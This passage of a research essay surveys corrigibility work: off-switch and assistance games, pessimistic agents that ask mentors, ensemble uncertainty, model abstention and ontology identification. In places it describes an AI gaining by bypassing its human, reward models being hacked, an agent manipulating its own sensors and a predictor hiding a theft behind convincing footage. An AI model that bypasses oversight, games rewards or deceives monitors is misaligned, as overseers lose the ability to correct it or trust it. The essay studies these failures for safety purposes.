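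Both sides seem right, because they are making different claims. An AI with a good enough prior can stop deferring without harming anyone, as Russell says. But reward uncertainty doesn't protect against a bad prior, and most people want an off switch to provide that protection.

### When people and AIs know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the AI share the same payoff, but each sees part of the situation. The AI can act, wait for the human or switch itself off.

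In their main example, an AI is helping someone delete files. Only the human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human doesn't know which code it has. The human's best response is to stop the AI on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and let it run the code on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. So it is best for the AI to bypass a perfectly rational human half the time, even though they want the same thing.

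Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is an optimal strategy for the AI if its information adds nothing to the human's, and that never waiting is optimal if the human's information adds nothing to the AI's. An AI whose world model comes to include everything people can see therefore no longer needs to ask them, even if the model is still far from complete.

One might expect the AI to wait more whenever the human learns something or the AI knows less. Neither is always true. In a second version of the example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

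| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always wait, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the whole number, the AI should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, for an average payoff of 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it always waited.

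This is because the AI can signal which code it has by waiting. If it waits only when it has code B, the human knows that it has code B, and can stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 1.1. If the human can't tell those versions apart, they can't use the signal, so the AI has no reason to send it.

Giving the AI less information can backfire because it may confuse a case in which it would have asked with one in which it wouldn't. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that an AI installs three equally common kinds of update on old and new computers, and only the human knows which kind of computer it is:

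| | Risky update | Minor update | Urgent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old computer | −5 | −1 | +10 |
| New computer | +5 | +1 | +10 |

An AI that can tell the updates apart should install urgent ones immediately and hold the others so that the human can stop them on old computers. If it can't tell minor updates from urgent ones, it should install both without asking. Holding every update would be worse, because the human couldn't stop the risky ones on old computers without also stopping the urgent ones. The less informed AI therefore asks about one kind of update instead of two.

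Letting the AI and the human communicate doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the AI one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the human infers nothing from the AI's waiting, telling the human more can even lower their shared payoff, so the AI might have a reason to keep the human less informed.

These games have one round, the human is rational, and asking the human carries no penalty. Nobody knows how often real situations resemble them. In every case with a rational human who understands the AI's strategy, bypassing the human raises the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture everything people care about, in which case an AI that bypasses someone also takes away their chance to notice what is missing.

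### Assistance games in larger worlds

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that doesn't know the design tries to help. The assistant's neural network predicts both the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

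With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

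This shows that an agent can maintain and use uncertainty over an enormous number of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues measured helpfulness, not whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They noted a related danger when they tried rewarding a simpler assistant only for the correct blocks it placed. This could encourage it to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

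Being open to correction also depends on how the agent interprets people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot and a human who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks remain. The human's shape needs both of them at the side, while another possible shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human acts as if building alone. If the human places a block at the side, that move is certain under the first shape and has a 50% chance under the second. A robot that started with probability $b$ on the correct shape therefore ends with

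$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is 25%, this is only 40%, so the robot places the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human placed the first block on top instead, the robot would complete the wrong shape by placing its own at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the human can't prevent the mistake. So even a prior that includes the correct goal doesn't guarantee that people can correct the robot in time.

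The problem disappears if the robot expects the human to choose informative moves. Somebody who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, so the robot can infer the correct shape from a block at the side, whatever it believed before. Here, a better model of people makes the robot easier to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved this for games in which every goal has its own signal, signalling carries no penalty, and the human is close to perfectly rational.

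People's goals can also change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated games in which the human's preference can change every round and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. They found efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

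That result concerns reward, not shutdown, but its setting suggests one way deference could last. If what people want today doesn't follow from what they wanted yesterday, the assistant never finishes learning what they want and can always gain from today's signal. How long deference lasts then depends on whether a better world model could predict the changes.

### When losing deference does harm

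A robot that asks less often may have learned what its owner wants, or it may have become confident about the wrong thing. Suppose two robots both believe the value of their next action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If asking reduces the value obtained by 0.05, as before, neither robot asks.

The first robot's beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that things it considers 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Over 1,000 such actions, it earns about 1,000. Asking each time would have earned about 954, so its owner is better off without the questions. The second robot's model lacks a feature its owner cares about, and its actions are really worth −1 on average, with the same spread. Over 1,000 actions it loses about 1,000, whereas asking each time would have limited the loss to about 46.

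Losing deference therefore does harm when the robot overrules people who are correcting its mistakes, but not when it overrules only people's own mistakes. The robot can keep rejecting valid corrections however much it learns, if it can't represent what it is getting wrong. Rare harms are a particular concern, because a capable agent's model can leave out unlikely events. If the robot with the stack of papers rounds a 1% chance of losing something important down to zero, its gain from asking falls from 0.08 to zero.

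We can't tell these cases apart by the robot's confidence, because both robots' estimates have the same mean and standard deviation. Somebody has to compare the robot's choices with what people want, including in situations where it no longer asks. Milli's test does part of this by checking the robot's model against people's orders before giving it more freedom. But Carey's robot that confuses two actions would still pass. That is a good reason to keep a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty, whether a verified module or preferences that give the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown.

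## Caution triggered by uncertain predictions

An agent that knows exactly what its owner wants may still not know what its next action will do. Uncertainty about reward won't make it stop in that case, so researchers have designed agents that stop, ask for help or assume the worst when their predictions are uncertain. A better world model makes these agents less cautious. Designers want this up to a point, because an agent that never stopped asking for help would be useless. But it becomes dangerous if the agent's measured uncertainty shrinks while its errors stay the same size, which can happen.

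### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that starts with a list of possible world models, perhaps an infinite one, and a prior probability for each. After every observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal M^\beta$. The agent values each plan by the model in the set that gives it the lowest expected reward, and follows the plan whose lowest value is highest:

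$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi .$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a household robot could clean the oven with its usual cleaner or a new one, and has three world models (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the new cleaner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
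| Value of the usual cleaner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability at first | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Probability later | 80% | 17% | 3% |

With $\beta$ at 95%, the robot at first needs all three models to reach the threshold. The lowest value any of them gives is 0 for the new cleaner and 0.5 for the usual one, so the robot keeps using the usual one. Later, the combined probability of A and B exceeds 95%, so the robot drops C and switches to the new cleaner, although it still believes there is a 3% chance that this will ruin the oven. With $\beta$ at 99%, the robot would have kept C and continued using the usual cleaner.

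### When the agent asks its mentor

Pessimism discourages an agent from trying anything new, so it might never learn that the new cleaner is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a *mentor*, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behavior from its current beliefs, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

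Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the robot has drawn model A and a mentor who would use the new cleaner. At first the mentor's advantage is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so the robot asks with probability 20%. Later the advantage falls to 0.1, so the probability falls to 5%.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking goes to zero. As evidence accumulates, the models in the set predict more accurately what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy, so its worst-case estimate approaches the value it will get. They also proved that this value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

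### Events that have never happened

Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let $E$ be an event the agent has never seen, such as starting a fire, which a program could recognise from the agent's observations and next action within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

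where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the correct world model. The proof uses a second model, a sort of gloomy twin of the correct one, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by the correct model's. While the twin is in the set, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks.

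This caution doesn't fade as the agent learns. Model C lost probability because its predictions were worse than the other models'. The twin can't lose probability to the correct model this way, because the two agree about everything that happens before a fire. Even a thousand days without a fire leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The agent can therefore become less cautious about oven cleaners while staying careful about fires, even if nobody has told it what a fire is.

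The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 1% and the twin is a thousandth as probable as the correct model. To keep the probability of causing $E$ below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more belief in the correct model. If that raised $w(\mu)$ to 50%, a $\beta$ of 99.9995% would be enough. A better starting world model therefore strengthens this mechanism.

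The guarantee also requires the correct model to be on the list, and it no longer covers $E$ once the mentor has caused $E$. The proofs don't establish how long it takes for questions to become rare. The agent can run only with very simple sets of models, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its properties.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this computational problem by replacing beliefs about world models with a measure of similarity between situations. In its setting, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these chances. Small risks therefore compound, and an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent never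 observes these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

The paper first proves that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the safe action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

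The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The other is *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

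With $L = 0.2$, copying the mentor's action from a situation 0.05 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks again. It also asks at random on a small share of steps. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe over $T$ steps, compared with the mentor, shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of questions grows no faster than $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

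That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some actions are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent does irreversible damage, the reward it loses as a result counts against it, even if it acts as well as it can afterward. Both the shortfall and the number of questions the agent asks grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

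These bounds allow many questions. Ignoring constants, the 2025 bound permits asking on about 3% of the first million steps if $n = 1$, 53% if $n = 10$ and 93% if $n = 100$. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would improve this considerably.

A better world model helps if it puts more distance between situations that differ in a dangerous way. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray look almost identical if size is just a number. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that measures similarity this way won't ask for help when it should, but an agent will if it has a richer representation that puts the two spots far apart. A more accurate model can also represent a particular variable less clearly, as the experiments on planetary orbits showed, and this may move dangerously different situations closer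 together. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent computes distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A more practical detector is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained for the same task with different random starting points or different data. The models agree where the data determine the answer but may extrapolate differently elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty. The agent can stop whenever the spread is too wide.

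An alarm based on disagreement between models can miss an error that they all share. Suppose the spread of their predictions is $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observations, and the alarm sounds when the spread is above 0.3. The spread is 0.302 after 11 observations and 0.289 after 12, so the alarm stops at the twelfth. If every model learned from the same faulty sensor and predicts 0.5 too high, that error is still 0.5 at the twelfth observation and at the millionth. A test that ended before the twelfth observation would make the alarm seem to detect the error, when it was sounding only because the models had too little data to agree.

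Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much error disagreement can reveal. Take $J$ models that score answers, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two models' errors. The error in the ensemble's average score, and the expected disagreement, are

$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

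These always add up to $\sigma^2$, so whatever correlation removes from the disagreement goes into the error of the average. With five models:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 σ² | 0.80 σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 σ² | 0.40 σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 σ² | 0.08 σ² | 1.1 |

This can't be fixed using the same scores alone, because they would be identical if the true quality of an answer were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by that amount. An outside measurement of quality is needed. A single one can still mislead, because its random noise looks the same as an error that all the models share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two measurements whose errors are unrelated.

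Shared error also matters more when the agent plans better. If errors are normally distributed and the models have no constant bias, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ options will pick one that the ensemble overrates by up to about $\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar e)\log K}$ on average. With $\rho = 0.9$, this limit is $2.9\sigma$ for 100 options and $4.1\sigma$ for 10,000.

### What happened with reward models

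Researchers tried ensembles on *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. A language model trained to raise its score will often find answers that the reward model overrates. In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), choosing the highest-scoring of many answers did not reduce true quality if the ensemble used its lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among its reward models. With reinforcement learning, preventing any loss of quality also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

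Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got more mixed results using real human preferences instead of synthetic ones. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and built five reward models from each, giving 25 per size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores differed on answers from a system trained against one of them. Scores differed most between reward models built from different language models, so these made the best ensembles. When the largest reward models were used to choose among summaries, the summaries picked by such an ensemble beat the original system's 90% of the time, as judged by a bigger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles built from a single language model and 85.3% for single reward models.

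Even in the most varied ensembles, the models shared some mistakes. About 8% of a helpful assistant's answers in the preference data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised this to roughly half. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and omitted numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

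Much of the later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave several small output layers one shared network, and found that this worked as well as a full ensemble in its first experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the network worked better against reward hacking than separate output layers did. I'd be wary of relying on these ensembles for safety, since models that share more of their training probably share more of their errors. Even models from different companies may share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite several studies that found correlated failures across large model families.

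### Whether language models know when they don't know

A language model can also monitor its own uncertainty and decline to answer when that uncertainty is high. This works only if the model estimates its own reliability well and acts on the estimate.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both. A model gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining, so it should have answered only if its confidence was at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The researchers told ten models the penalty and gave them questions from several sets, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether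 to answer made almost no difference.

A simple program that applied the formula to each model's stated confidence did better than all ten models' own decisions on the hard exam. For penalties of 10 or more, it raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The results support this, but all ten scores with the program were still below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. The stated confidence was also far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

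Better calibration didn't lead to better decisions. The version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons before answering had a gap of 47 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 74 for the ordinary version. Yet its decisions matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time, compared with the ordinary version's 18%, presumably because it reported more doubt but kept answering. Gemini 3 Flash was also better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its decisions matched its confidence less often.

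These models are from 2025. Newer evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that tests models on factual questions they can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy on the benchmark closely tracks model size. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model at the time, but its hallucination rate was 88%.

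Google reduced how often the model guessed in the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with almost no change in accuracy. Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55%, against 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Out of 100 questions, the older model got about 39 wrong and declined 5, while the newer one got about 22 wrong and declined about 22.

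Models from different companies also differ widely. In the same Artificial Analysis listing, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 25% when it answered without reasoning first. If a person took over whenever a model declined to answer, that person would receive 75% of the questions Haiku failed to answer correctly, compared with about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%, but MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. So we can't infer that a language model will stop when it should just because its knowledge has improved. Someone has to measure that for each new model. A test of factual recall doesn't measure whether the model can tell that an action is risky.

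### When caution should fade

An agent is justified in asking less often if its errors have decreased along with its uncertainty. Designers can check this by reviewing a random sample of the decisions it made without asking. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the designers can be 95% confident that the error rate for such decisions is below 1%.

That check goes out of date when the environment changes. Suppose a manufacturer alters the usual oven cleaner so that it damages the oven, but keeps the same bottle. The predictions of the robot's ensemble still agree, since all its members learned from the old cleaner. The distance rule finds many similar situations in which the mentor approved. Cohen and Hutter's result covers only events that depend on what the agent has observed and does next, and here the observations are the same as before. If the label had changed, the distance rule might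 have detected the change.

Asking some questions at random, regardless of the agent's uncertainty, helps with a hidden change. Suppose 10% of the robot's actions become wrong and its owner checks a random 1% of actions. The owner will find the first error after 1,000 actions on average, by which time the robot will have made about 100 mistakes. If the owner checks only 0.1%, these figures rise to 10,000 actions and 1,000 mistakes. Plaut and colleagues' agent also asks random questions, but their share falls towards zero, which is reasonable only because the proof assumes that the mentor's policy never changes. If the world can change, it seems better to let the questions triggered by uncertainty become rare but keep the random checks at a fixed rate.

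Once a check has found a change, the agent should also discard all evidence from before it. In the ensemble example, this brings the alarm back until the twelfth new observation. These measures are not enough for actions where a single mistake would be catastrophic, because a random check will probably come too late. Those actions need a person's approval every time, however confident the agent has become.

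## Constraints written in concepts the agent has learned

Requiring a person's approval for dangerous actions works only if something in the agent can recognise a dangerous action. A neural network's world model contains only numbers, so to apply a rule such as "Do not harm a person", designers have to decide which numbers stand for a person and which stand for harm. Their choice has to stay correct when the model changes.

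### Three ways to tie a rule to a model

With a *hand-chosen variable*, programmers design the model's *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. They include an entry called "person" with a field for injuries, and the rule forbids any plan that the model predicts would raise that field above zero.

People label thousands of predicted outcomes as harmful or harmless, and a *learned classifier* is trained to imitate their labels. The rule blocks any plan whose predicted outcome the classifier marks as harmful.

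The last way uses a *direction in the model's internal activity*. A neural network represents each situation as a list of numbers, or a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions. If situations with an injured person lie further along some direction $w$, the rule can block any plan for which $w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually find $w$ by training a probe on labelled examples, though *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that found directions related to truth without labels.

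These ties fail differently when the ontology changes. If a new model has no "person" entry, the program stops with an error, which alerts engineers to the problem. A direction can fail without causing an error, because $w \cdot h$ still produces a number after retraining. If the network has 4,000 dimensions and its new direction for injury is unrelated to the old one, the cosine of the angle between them will typically be about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, so the rule's input will be almost pure noise. How far concepts move in practice is an empirical question, and some researchers expect the concepts of capable models to converge.

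### One rule, several translations

Suppose an agent that runs a building's ventilation must keep "air quality" at 60 or above on a scale from 0 to 100. Its first model treats air as one substance with a single quality. A better model represents oxygen, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide separately and has no variable for air quality, so the rule must be translated into the new model's variables.

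In all the past data (simplified here), air got worse only because people were breathing in closed rooms. Each extra part per million of carbon dioxide came with one part per million less oxygen, and there was never any carbon monoxide. If $C$, $O$ and $M$ are the amounts of carbon dioxide, oxygen and carbon monoxide in parts per million, every formula of the following form fits the old readings perfectly:

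$$Q = 100 - \frac{a(C-400) + (1-a)(209{,}500-O)}{20} - bM.$$

The weight $a$ can take any value because the two bracketed amounts were always equal, and $b$ can take any value because $M$ was always zero. The table compares three choices, with scores outside the scale cut off at 0 or 100:

| Situation | Carbon dioxide only ($a=1$, $b=0$) | Oxygen only ($a=0$, $b=0$) | All three gases ($a=½$, $b=1$) |
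|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded meeting room: $C$ = 1,500, $O$ = 208,400, $M$ = 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Faulty gas heater: $C$ = 1,000, $O$ = 208,900, $M$ = 400 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Sealed room with a carbon dioxide filter: $C$ = 600, $O$ = 170,000, $M$ = 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking carbon dioxide cylinder, with oxygen topped up: $C$ = 10,000, $O$ = 209,500, $M$ = 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The version with all three gases blocks every dangerous case here, but nothing in the past data favours it. Setting $b$ to −1 fits that data equally well, but makes carbon monoxide count as an improvement.

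A more detailed world model distinguishes more cases that the past data don't settle. If the agent records each of the three gases only as normal or abnormal, there are eight combinations, and the past data contain two of them. The rule could permit or forbid each of the other six, so $2^6 = 64$ different rules fit the past data. With a fourth gas that was always normal, the number is $2^{14}$, or 16,384. A preference for simple rules would remove most of these, but it wouldn't decide between "carbon dioxide only" and "oxygen only", which are both simple.

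### When the concept moves and when the world does

This example contains two separate failures. When the new model replaced the single variable, the rule stopped working even on an ordinary office day, because the model now represented the concept elsewhere. The gas heater would have defeated the rule even with the old model and its variable intact, because the concept had never covered that case.

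Engineers can detect a moved concept by running old labelled cases through the new model and checking whether the rule gives the same answers. That check can't detect the problem with the heater, because all the translations agree on the old cases. A better model can still help, because it can represent carbon monoxide, which the crude model couldn't. This at least reveals that the rule has several possible meanings, so someone can choose between them before the heater arrives.

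### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a goal automatically. The method applies to a utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, and it would work the same way for a rule that assigns 1 to permitted states and 0 to forbidden ones.

The method looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. To find $\phi$, the method also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction. With a good pair, you can translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as you would without translating.

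Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ hold the old and new models' transition probabilities for action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ hold the probabilities of each observation in each state. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over states. The method chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

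(The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, but the paper's text makes the intention clear.)

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, each end mapped to the matching end, and the new middle place mapped with a probability of about one half to each of the two old inner places. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as it should. If its goal had been the second place from the left, the same map would have given the new middle place a value of about 0.5, even though nobody had chosen that value.

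De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would develop better ones. It works only between models that have finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. A more basic problem for safety is that the method matches states that look and behave alike. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so the method might well match a room full of it to the old state "good air".

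Designers could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, whose format never changes. De Blanc rejected this because the agent may then manipulate its sensors instead of changing the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) tries to prevent this self-delusion by defining the goal on the environment model that the agent learns. This requires some assumptions about the environment, so designers must still find the parts of the model that the goal refers to.

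### Yudkowsky's diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, even given unlimited computing power. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* gives a hypothetical example in which the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. Their agent's model labels carbon atoms 6, and the agent's goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to four other 6s.

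The agent then discovers nuclear physics. The common-sense response is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, but *Ontology identification* offers no general formula for such redefinitions and calls finding one an open problem. The problem could also arise well before the agent discovers new physics, if it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Keeping the agent's ontology fixed doesn't help. An agent that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms still has to explain quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation may be a giant computer, made of these atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer. Its goal would still be tied to the variable its programmers chose, but that variable would no longer refer to anything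 real.

Translating a concept into a new model can also settle questions nobody has considered. Carbon-14 has six protons like ordinary carbon but two more neutrons, so a translation of "carbon" has to either include or exclude it. Similarly, if a model replaces "person" with the parts and abilities that make up a mind, any translation of "person" determines how much chimpanzees matter, because they have some of these and lack others. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to work out what "programmers" refers to in its new model.

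*Ontology identification* suggests that programmers describe what they want by its structure. For carbon, a program would search the model for clusters of six things of one kind near six of another, joined to similar clusters. The programmers could repeat the search after every update to the model. They would need to be able to read the model's contents, which is hard with a large neural network.

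### Armstrong's model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, whose impact penalty relied on a list of variables, later suggested concentrating on the change from one imperfect model to the next, since nobody has a perfect model to aim for. Let $q$ take each detailed situation $s$ in the new model to its description in the old one. A new rule $R^*$ is an acceptable translation of the old rule $R$ if

$$R^*(s) = R(q(s))$$

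in every situation the old model covered. Many translations usually pass. If several simple ones pass but disagree about new situations, the rule has *splintered*, as the air-quality rule did. Not every new variable causes this. If the ventilation agent learned to track nitrogen, and nitrogen never varied, the translations would still agree.

Armstrong recommends that an agent ask people for guidance, or become more cautious, when this happens. The ventilation agent could obey every simple translation of the rule until someone chose between them. Unlike caution triggered by uncertain predictions, this caution can remain even when the agent predicts perfectly, because it may know exactly how much carbon monoxide is in a room without knowing whether the rule forbids it.

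Every comparison has to start from the original training data. Suppose an update first gives the agent a model with carbon dioxide but not oxygen. The rule has only one obvious translation into that model, so it becomes "carbon dioxide only". When a second update adds oxygen, the new rule carries over unambiguously. Checking each update against the previous one finds nothing wrong, but comparing the original data directly with the final model would reveal a choice between translations. Armstrong's definition still leaves designers to decide what counts as a simple translation, and it also can't detect a danger for which the new model has no variable.

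### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers models that people can't read at all. The designers would train the system to answer questions such as "Is anyone hurt?", then write their rules in terms of its answers instead of finding the right variable themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and proposed actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these may protect the diamond, but others may let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. To predict that the video will keep showing a diamond, the predictor probably has to represent the theft, so it would contain the information people need to detect it.

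The designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters could result:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond's location and puts it into human terms.
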